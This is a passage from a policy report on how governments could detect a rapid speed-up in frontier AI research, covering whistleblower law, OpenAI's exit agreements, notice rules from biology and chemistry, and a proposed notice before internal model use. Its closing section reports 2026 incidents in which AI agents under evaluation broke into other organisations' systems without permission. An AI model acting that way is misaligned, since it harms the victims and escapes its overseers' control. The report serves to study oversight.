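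A security clearance might also lead a researcher who is alarmed by an internal model to keep quiet, even with colleagues. People with clearances promise for life not to disclose classified information, and may discuss it only with cleared people who need to know. US rules allow officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own measurements don't become secret just because a cleared employee has seen them. But an employee who has heard a classified assessment of a model may not be sure which facts came from the assessment and which came from the company's own work. A written list of what the employee remains free to discuss would help, as would clearing an independent director as well as managers, so that the board could get a full account.

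### When officials are slow to decide

The table applies the rule for warning in time to a resident who checks the figures every week and reports the same day. Officials then take 5 days to understand the report. The time officials need to act differs by column, from the usual 15 days to 200, roughly how long the Federal Reserve had spent on its unfinished agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

| Length of takeoff | 15 days to act | 45 days to act | 200 days to act |
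|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 180 days | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A private evaluator with the same weekly data and a duty to tell officials within 72 hours would do as well in the first column as the resident. The resident could tell officials up to three days sooner, which matters only in the shortest takeoffs.

A liaison without access to the data would have to wait for the company to notice the takeoff. If the company told the liaison within a day of noticing, it could take 9 days to recognise a 30-day takeoff and still leave the government time to respond, compared with 7 days under a 72-hour reporting deadline. Faster government decisions would gain more time than either post. If officials had agreed on their response beforehand and could act in 5 days, a resident's warning of a 30-day takeoff would come in time even if the first signs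 took 13 days to appear.

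## Employees who report concerns

A resident official would learn of a takeoff from weekly figures, but some employees would know sooner because their own work would change. Pretraining researchers watch a model's loss throughout a training run and could see within days that a new method works far better than the last one. Evaluation staff see test scores, often before most of their colleagues can use the model. Engineers who run internal AI agents know how many copies are running, what they are working on, and how often people have to step in. Outsiders don't see these signs, and Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces none of the user reports or press coverage that follow a launch.

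Any of these employees could call an official the same day, but their company might punish them for it. The laws against retaliation mostly protect people who report violations, and a company that doubles the speed of its research may not have committed one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had been threatening to take away departing employees' equity to keep them quiet. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reports, which described an exit agreement that barred people for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. The blogger Hasnain quotes a separation letter that gave the departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose vested equity. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

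Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the company's non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After Vox's first report on May 17, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and denied having known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. On May 23, OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement clauses and promised not to cancel their equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

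On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let staff raise concerns openly, while protecting trade secrets
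- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Whistleblowers also complained to the securities regulator, the SEC, that the agreements were illegal. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a July 1 letter urging the commission to act. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman on August 1 asking for the revised agreements by August 15. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has been widely reported, though the commission can investigate without announcing it.

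The SEC still enforces the rule the whistleblowers cited, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting its staff. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former employees give up whistleblower awards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). But the rule concerns possible violations of securities law, so it would seldom help an employee concerned about what a model can do.

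### What the law protects

California's SB 53 is the main US law written for AI employees. Besides requiring companies to report, it forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff for reporting concerns, or enforcing contracts that stop them from doing so. In 2025, Senator Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

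| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill (not yet law) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" | Current and former employees and independent contractors | People with a work-related link to the company, including contractors |
| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system | A breach of the AI Act |
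| What must they believe? | They need "reasonable cause to believe" it | They must reasonably believe it | They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |
| Whom may they tell? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, a member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with power to act | The AI Office, national authorities or the company |

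SB 53's definition of covered employees is vague. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but a pretraining researcher, who might be the first to notice a takeoff, may not. According to the California Assembly's analysis, contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill.

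Narrow definitions of who is covered have undermined whistleblower laws before. Senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The federal AI bill has a similar gap. A METR researcher who tests a developer's model under a partnership is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, and so might have no protection.

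SB 53's employee provisions, unlike the quarterly summaries, also apply to models below the 10^26 threshold, as long as the company has trained or begun to train at least one model above it. Staff could therefore report a danger from an efficient model that the company had left out of its summaries.

The federal bill has been pending since May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the best chance of a vote. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Like the FRONTIER Act, the proposed protections will lapse if this Congress does not pass them.

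### A takeoff that breaks no law

Suppose a pretraining researcher in California learns that the company's research has doubled in speed. Nobody has been hurt, and the company has not lied. Most states' whistleblower laws would not protect the researcher, because there is no violation to report. New York is an exception because its general employment law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, although Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions in the state's RAISE Act.

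SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law, but the researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the acceleration created a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which requires a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. LawAI observes that employees can rarely estimate harm this precisely, and expects the requirement to discourage reports. The researcher could argue that people were losing the ability to supervise the models. That argument would be stronger if the models had already evaded a control than if the only evidence was a graph of falling loss.

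The federal standard has no minimum number of deaths. Courts have applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to government employees for decades, looking at how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Faster research is clearly important, but the harm it might lead to is hard to specify or date. The bill also requires a "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues would delete this phrase because they say it would make the employee prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and would let the company defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic".

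The EU directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. An employee could use this against a company that kept a model in-house to avoid the AI Act's duties. But the Act may not apply to such a model, and the directive can't easily protect someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

A 2016 federal statute also gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official, but again only to report a suspected violation of law. The pace of a company's research is probably a trade secret. If a researcher reported that pace as dangerous but not illegal, SB 53 could protect them from dismissal, provided it covered them, but the federal statute would not give them immunity.

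Existing law offers a way around the problem. LawAI notes that any employee, not just a covered one, may tell a government agency if a large developer breaches the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. If a company commits in its framework to certain steps once AI doubles the pace of progress, and managers don't take them, the researcher can report a violation. This route would be much more reliable if companies had a duty to notify the government when their AI reached a capability threshold. A company that kept quiet would then be breaking the law, and everyone who knew the threshold had been reached could report the violation under ordinary whistleblower rules.

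### Days for an inspection, months for a case

No employee is publicly known to have told officials about a sudden rise in an unreleased model's capabilities, so any estimate of how quickly officials would learn of one this way has to be based on other kinds of reports.

| Case | First concern to report | Report to first official step | Report to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Up to five years | At least 18 days | No widely reported penalty |
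| Theranos's blood tests | About 17 months | A few days | Nearly 10 months |
| Bernard Madoff's fraud | Some months | More than five years | More than eight years |

The first official step on OpenAI came on July 19, 2024, when Grassley's staff asked the company for records, 18 days after the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. The article appeared on July 12, and Grassley raised it with Altman on August 1, at least two months after the testing.

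Erika Cheung left the blood-testing company Theranos in April 2014, worried that its results were unreliable, and wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015. Inspectors visited within days. They already had the power to enter the laboratory and the training to judge what they found. The regulator revoked the laboratory's licence in July 2016.

Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another investment firm, gave the SEC detailed evidence against Madoff in May 2000. The commission opened an investigation in early 2006, after further submissions, and closed it without uncovering the fraud. The officials who received the evidence didn't understand it. The FBI arrested Madoff in December 2008.

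Going public can get attention sooner. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, senators were working on a bipartisan safety bill largely because of the resignation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). But a week after the posts, none of three AI bills had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warning was also general, with no test score or date that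 officials could check.

The next table applies the rule for warning in time to show how many days an employee would have, from the start of a takeoff, to notice it, decide what to do and report it. Officials again need 5 days to understand the report and 15 to act. The second column adds a week for an inspection. In the third, the employee first uses the company's internal channel and waits 30 days for a reply, because SB 53 requires large developers to update anonymous reporters monthly.

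| Length of takeoff | Straight to specialists | With a week's inspection | After one month in the internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 3 days | Too late |
| 60 days | 40 days | 33 days | 10 days |
| 90 days | 70 days | 63 days | 40 days |
| 180 days | 160 days | 153 days | 130 days |

If officials had to prove wrongdoing before acting, and this took six months, the warning would come too late in every row of the table. A tip is therefore useful only if it can start an inspection on its own. California isn't set up for this. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the employee hotline passes calls on to other agencies.

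Legal protection from retaliation also takes effect slowly. Under the federal bill, an employee would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if the department had reached no final decision after 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement and double back pay, but long after most of the takeoffs in the table had ended. SB 53 is quicker, because a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe a company has retaliated must issue a temporary order against it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar power, along with a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

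### Why an employee might stay silent

Equity is probably still the strongest reason for employees to stay silent. Double back pay would do little for someone whose shares are worth far more than their salary, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. When a company expects its research lead to make it enormously valuable, its staff also have more to gain from keeping the secret. Employees on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and the bill doesn't protect their immigration status. The fines are unlikely to deter a company either. California can impose $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

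Disputed dismissals also discourage colleagues from raising concerns. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, so other employees can't tell how safe it is to object.

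Some employees stay silent out of loyalty, or because they think their company is more careful than its rivals. This may be changing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, and more than 1,300 people signed the Pacing the Frontier statement. But endorsing a general warning takes less courage than giving an official a confidential figure that only a few people know.

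A company can also limit the number of people who know, by confining a project to a small team. If each of *n* people who know about a takeoff has the same chance *p* of reporting it in time, and they decide independently, then:

**chance that somebody reports = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

If each person who knows about a concern has a 2% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 98% if 200 people know, 33% if 20 know and about 10% if five know. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, since one person's report may encourage others, or a threat may silence the whole team. Members of a small team are also easier to identify, which probably makes each of them less likely to report.

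Automation could reduce the number of employees who know enough to report concerns, even if no one intends secrecy. If AI agents choose the experiments, run them and summarise the results, fewer people see the details, and those who do may depend on the agents' summaries. Governments could therefore learn less from employees during the kind of takeoff in which they would most need the information.

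### Contacts, advice and replies

Employees need to know whom to contact with a concern. Under SB 53 they can report to the attorney general's office, but specialists would recognise the significance of a training curve much sooner. CAISI could name a few technically trained staff, give them an encrypted line and share their contact details with employees at every frontier developer. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to "a federal authority", which should include CAISI, although LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

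Employees may also want advice before they commit to reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which published Gitau and colleagues' analysis, runs a service that puts anonymous questions from insiders to outside experts. Without naming the company or the model, an evaluator could ask whether a capability jump of a given size is alarming. A lawyer could say whether the employee counts as covered. The advice would have to come within hours, because an employee with 10 days to report can't spend two weeks finding it.

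Officials should also have to answer reports. The EU directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Those deadlines suit an ordinary investigation but not a 30-day takeoff. For reports about a capability jump, a law could require the agency to reply within one day and decide within three whether to inspect. If the agency doesn't reply, the employee has to either give up or go public, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting those disclosures if other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

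### False alarms and leaks

Employees will sometimes be wrong, and some will have grievances. A researcher may mistake a lucky run for a breakthrough, or see only the part of a project that is going well. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time.

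Officials could handle false alarms if their first response to each report was small. If they received 20 reports a year and two specialists spent a week on each, the work would take 40 person-weeks, less than one full-time job. In most checks, officials would ask the company for the model's start date, its test scores and its share of research compute. They should ask several developers for the same records at irregular intervals, so that a request doesn't reveal that somebody has made a report. More drastic steps, such as restricting a training run, should wait until the records confirm the employee's account.

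Leaks are a more serious problem. A rival could learn a new training method from a leaked report, and foreign intelligence services would try to get into any system that collected such reports. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and its attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Employees can reduce the danger further by leaving the training method out of their reports. An official can act if told that a model entered internal use on August 3, that it scored twice as high as its predecessor on research tasks, and which log to check for confirmation. A rival could not learn how to build the model from these facts.

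## Notice before dangerous research in biology and chemistry

Employees can report a dangerous project only once they know about it, and by then the work has usually begun. Some laws on biology and chemistry require earlier notice. Stix and colleagues looked at several safety-critical industries for lessons on internal AI use. They focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, where harm can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly, as it might with AI.

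The laws differ in what triggers them. British rules on genetically modified organisms apply from the first laboratory work. Whether US rules on dangerous pathogens apply depends mainly on who pays for the research, and US rules on new chemicals mostly don't apply until a company is ready to manufacture them.

### British rules on genetically modified organisms

A British laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before it first makes or uses GMOs at a site. It assesses the risk of each project and assigns the project to one of four classes. HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* gives the waiting periods for work with microorganisms, which run from the day HSE acknowledges the notice:

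| Risk class | First project of this class | Later projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none or negligible) | Start once HSE acknowledges the notice for the site | No notice |
| 2 (low) | Start after 45 days unless HSE objects | Start once HSE acknowledges the notice |
| 3 and 4 (moderate and high) | Wait for HSE's consent; decision within 90 days | Wait for HSE's consent; decision within 45 days |

*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* give HSE 10 working days to send the acknowledgement for class 3 and 4 work. A laboratory may therefore have to wait more than three months to start its first high-risk project.

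Companies have the same duties as universities and hospitals. The class depends on the risk, not the purpose of the work, according to HSE's *GMOs and the law*, so calling a project research doesn't exempt it. A laboratory must also notify HSE of any significant change, which is one that raises or alters the risk and requires staff to work differently. The main weakness is that laboratories classify their own projects. A laboratory that underestimated a risk could put a dangerous project in class 1 and not notify HSE, although HSE's inspectors can examine class 1 work too.

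### US rules on pathogens

The Biden administration issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered research that scientists could reasonably expect to make certain pathogens or toxins more dangerous. A committee at the university or company would review the project and write a plan to reduce the risk, and the federal agency funding the work would decide whether it could go ahead. The plan could take 90 days, and the agency's review about 90 more.

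On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. It gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

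The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for such research. If a project could produce a dangerous result, a new federal body of officials and outside experts must review it before an agency funds it. The review should take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. If ongoing research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

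Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance on the new policy, but NIH, the main US funder of medical research, doesn't appear to have published any. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Some researchers' work has therefore been suspended for 19 months, since May 2025. Microbiologists also object to the policy's breadth. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes their professional society's warning that stopping these kinds of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

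### US rules on new chemicals

Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures or imports a new chemical for commercial purposes. EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days, and since 2016 companies have had to wait for the agency's decision on the chemical's risk.

The law exempts small quantities that a company makes solely for research, as long as a technically qualified person supervises the work and the company warns those who handle the substance about known risks. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs. A chemist can therefore invent and test a new substance without telling EPA. An AI law with the same exemption would cover releases but not most internal use.

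A separate clause, section 8(e), partly fills this gap. If a company learns of evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, it must tell EPA immediately. EPA applies this duty to research chemicals too, so it should hear of one that turns out to be unexpectedly toxic, even though it might never hear of an ordinary one.

The next table compares the rules.

| | British GMO rules | US pathogen policy, 2024 | US pathogen policy, 2026 | US chemical rules |
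|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice? | First GMO work at a site; each project above class 1; significant changes | Work likely to make certain pathogens or toxins more dangerous | Work with any biological agent that has a non-trivial chance of a dangerous result | Commercial manufacture or import of a new substance |
| How long is the wait? | Up to 90 days after acknowledgement | Up to about 180 days | About 90 days after the review body gets the papers | 90 to 180 days |
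| Who reviews? | HSE | A local committee, then the federal funder | A local committee, then a federal review body | EPA |
| What is the penalty? | Unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, under general safety law | Loss of federal funding | Loss of federal funding for up to five years | Fines of nearly $50,000 a day; prison for knowing violations |
| Does it cover privately funded work? | Yes | Only at institutions that also take federal money | Only at institutions that also take federal money, which report it once a year | Yes, except small-scale research |

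### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. NIH had helped fund both teams, so officials knew about the research before it began.

No government-wide US policy required the teams to report when a virus first spread between ferrets. Both teams sent papers to journals that August, and on September 12 Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta. The government then asked its biosecurity advisory board to review the two papers. On December 20, the government announced the board's advice to publish them without the details needed to repeat the work. NIH staff may have heard the results informally before the autumn, but the government's formal review started with finished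 manuscripts.

Either of the US policies in the table would have covered these experiments at the proposal stage, because the teams set out to make the virus more transmissible and used federal money. Officials would also have learned the result weeks or months before the conference if the teams had been required to report it within 24 hours.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

On October 14, 2022, Boston University researchers posted a draft paper on a coronavirus they had made by adding the omicron variant's spike protein to the original strain. They wanted to know why omicron caused milder illness. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected, while omicron killed none, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022). In earlier research, the original strain had killed every mouse of this highly susceptible type, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

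Emily Erbelding, an official at NIAID, the part of NIH that funds infectious-disease research, said her agency should have heard about the work beforehand. The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research* quotes her as saying staff would have wanted to discuss the plans and to send the work to a federal review committee if it met the definition in the policy at the time.

The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that the virus had not gained function. Its own safety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. The draft paper credited NIH grants, but the university argued that "funding streams for tools do not require an obligation to report", according to GBH's *Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate* (2022).

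Lauer (2022), an NIH deputy director, wrote to the university about five grants the paper cited. In reply, Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, said the researchers should not have cited three of them and that the other two had paid only for shared equipment. One of the three had helped fund the method the team later used to build the hybrid, but Waters considered the new experiment outside that grant's scope.

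Outside experts also disagreed. Syra Madad, a member of the government's biosecurity board, told the *Times* that the study appeared to meet the criteria for federal review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, did not consider it particularly risky, because the coronavirus was already widespread and had evolved well beyond the variants in the experiment.

The university had the better case under the rules as written. The policy applied to proposals for federal money, and Zimmer and Mueller found that officials generally did not apply it to experiments that scientists thought of after winning a grant. The head of the Boston team called it "a murky world", according to Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

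NIAID had the stronger argument about what the rules should have required, because an early conversation would have taken little effort. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* describes a Texas team that told NIAID before doing almost identical work. The agency cleared the project on condition that the team stop if the virus became more dangerous.

A long wait would also have delayed potentially useful findings. The Boston study appeared in *Nature* three months later, and *Coronavirus ‘chimera’ made in lab shows what makes omicron seemingly less deadly* (Achenbach, 2023) reported that the study had found a mutation that might help explain omicron's mildness and give scientists a new target for treatments.

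### Surprises, private money and local review

A rule based on what researchers expect works best when they are trying to produce the dangerous result, as in the bird flu experiments. The Boston researchers could not know in advance whether their hybrid would behave more like omicron or the original strain. The new US policy handles surprises better, since scientists must stop and report within 24 hours. But they first have to recognise that a result is dangerous, which depends on what they compare it with. The Boston hybrid, for example, looked alarming compared with omicron but reassuring compared with the original strain.

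AI developers face the same problem in choosing what to compare a new model with. A small, cheap model might be weaker than the company's best model but far better than the model it replaces in thousands of research agents. A notice should compare the new model with both.

Privately funded research is the largest gap in the US pathogen rules. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money and to propose any new laws they needed. More than eight months after that deadline, the 2026 policy left the subject to a working group. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of funding later.

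If AI law copied this approach, it would miss nearly all frontier research, because companies and their investors pay for it. The threat of losing grants would not deter a developer that has none. Losing federal contracts would matter more, but a company with a large research lead might accept that. The British approach is a better model because it applies to the activity regardless of who pays for it. The United States already does something similar by requiring anyone who works with anthrax or certain other dangerous agents to register.

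Local reviewers can start quickly and already understand the work, but they belong to the organisation whose project they are judging. Government agencies can face the same conflict when they judge their own scientists' work. In September 2022, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a study of mice infected with coronaviruses carrying an omicron spike. The FDA decided that federal review did not apply, partly because its scientists had not intended to make the virus more potent. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the *Times* that any research that could be expected to enhance such a pathogen needs review, whatever its purpose. The National Institutes of Health said it had sent only three studies to the federal committee since 2017.

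Publishing reviewers' decisions can help. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires biosafety committees to post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025. AI developers couldn't safely publish every decision to start using a model internally, but they could send CAISI a record of each one, including any objections from their staff.

The 2026 pathogen policy also has a good safeguard against scientists defining danger too narrowly when they assess their own proposals. They must state in writing whether a proposal could be dangerous, and the federal review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If CAISI checked a quarter of AI developers' statements that a new model needed no notice, a company that made four false statements would have about a 68% chance of having at least one of them checked.

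### When a new model goes into use

A pathogen experiment has a written protocol and a starting date, but a model gains its abilities gradually during training. Notice at the start of training would come before anyone knew what the model could do, and notice at the end would come too late for any snapshots of the model that employees had already used.

Access is easier to date because employees and AI agents need permission to use a snapshot, and the company's systems can log when they get it. A notice rule could apply when anyone outside the team that trains and tests a model first uses it, or when the model first does AI research itself. A company might try to delay notice by adding hundreds of people to the testing team, so the law should also limit the team's size and how much computing power it can give the model.

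Many models will keep improving after they enter use. Britain's rule on significant changes suggests how to handle this, but the company must compare each version with the one described in its last notice. Suppose a rise of 10 percentage points on a research test requires a new notice, and a model improves by one point in each of 20 updates. The company would report twice under this method, but would never have to report if it compared each update only with the one before.

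This would complement notice at a capability threshold, which Congress could add to the FRONTIER Act. Notice at the threshold would cover any model that reached a dangerous level, however it got there, while notice before internal use would give officials a baseline for measuring later changes.

### What the notice would contain

Stix and colleagues recommend a full account of a model before its internal use. A legal notice could be shorter, but it should also commit the company to limits on how it will use the model. These limits would serve the same purpose as a laboratory protocol.

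| Item | What the company would state |
|---|---|
| Model | Its internal name, the model it came from, and the date when use will begin |
| Users | How many employees and AI agents will have access, and for what work |
| Permissions | Whether it can change training code, start experiments or use the internet |
| Abilities | Scores on AI research tests, beside those of the company's strongest model and the one it replaces |
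| Expected effect | How much faster the company expects its research to go |
| Scale | The largest share of research computing power the model may use without a new notice |
| Safeguards | How staff will monitor it, which tests remain unfinished, and who can switch it off |

The company would have to send an amendment before it deliberately exceeded any limit. If the model did something unexpected, such as speeding up research far more than predicted, the company would have 24 hours to report it, as scientists do under the 2026 pathogen policy. Officials could compare the result with the company's forecast instead of arguing about what counts as dramatic progress.

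HSE accepts less detail about familiar genetic constructs than about new ones. CAISI could likewise let one notice cover a series of similar snapshots, as long as they stayed within limits stated in the notice. If government staff worked inside the developer, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, they could check that it kept to those limits. The notice would not need to describe the training method, the developer's most valuable secret, because officials can understand what the model can do without knowing how it was trained.

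### How long developers could wait

AI developers replace their models much faster than laboratories replace pathogens, so they could not easily tolerate waiting periods like Britain's. A 90-day wait would have kept Claude Mythos Preview out of internal use until late May 2026, and Anthropic released the model's successors in June.

The cost of waiting depends on how useful the new model is, because employees can keep working with the old one. If the new model would multiply the pace of research by *s*, then a wait of *W* days costs

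**(*s* − 1) × *W***

days of research at the old pace. The table gives the cost for a modest improvement and for a model that doubles the pace.

| Wait | Cost if research would go 20% faster | Cost if research would go twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 days | 1 day |
| 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| 10 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| 45 days | 9 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 90 days |

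Companies' own behaviour is the best evidence of how long a wait they will tolerate. Anthropic accepted a one-day wait for its review of Mythos Preview. Five days would probably be bearable too, especially if the company sent the notice during safety testing and added the results before use began, because some or all of the wait would then overlap with the testing. A 45-day wait would give a company with a very strong model a powerful reason to get around the rule.

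In five days, officials would not have time to repeat the company's tests, but they could ask questions and decide whether the model needed closer attention. If they found a serious problem, the law could let them extend the wait once, by another five days, provided they gave their reasons in writing.

If officials didn't reply, the company could go ahead, as with low-risk GMO work in Britain. Requiring companies to wait for consent would be safer when officials were merely slow, but a pause without a fixed end can last a long time, as the 19-month suspension of some US pathogen research shows. Treating silence as permission is less of a problem here than in OpenAI's plan for evaluation before release, because officials would still have the notice and could act on it later.

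A company could give notice and start immediately if the model was no stronger than one it had already reported, or if employees would use it only for routine tasks such as drafting documents. The five-day wait would apply to stronger models that will do AI research or can change training code.

The notice can describe a model's test scores and the company's expectations, but it can't show how much the model has sped up research. The company should therefore report the measured effect after the first week of use. Suppose a 30-day takeoff begins on the day employees start using the model, and the company sends the first week's figures, which reveal the takeoff, on day 8. Officials who need 5 days to understand the figures and 15 to act would finish on day 28, two days before the takeoff ends. If the company measured the effect after two weeks instead of one, they would finish on day 35.

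## Why developers may report late, narrowly or favourably

A company's notice about an internal model is useful only if it is prompt and complete. In the summer of 2026, several developers had to decide what to disclose and when, after models they were evaluating got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. What they did is the best available evidence of how they might report on their own research.

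### The incidents of 2026

The dates below come from company statements and news reports. A dash means that this coverage gives no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | FBI: before July 20, from Hugging Face | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
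| OpenAI: a customer of Modal Labs | During the same breach | — | — | July 28, from a Modal executive |
| Anthropic: first cases | During earlier tests | Late July | — | By July 31 |
| Meta: one case | During a safety test | — | — | Early August |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May, for about two months | Weeks before September 4 | European Commission: by September 7 | September 4 from researchers; September 5 from OpenAI |

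On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, wrote that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI realised only then that the agent was its own. The two companies first spoke on July 20, and OpenAI went public about the incident the next day. Most of these dates come from Reuters' reporting, which Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* summarises. OpenAI said Reuters' account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

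By then Hugging Face had reported the breach to the FBI, so the US government apparently first heard of it from the victim. The National (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had notified federal agencies. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on July 23 that the White House's top technology adviser had been briefed.

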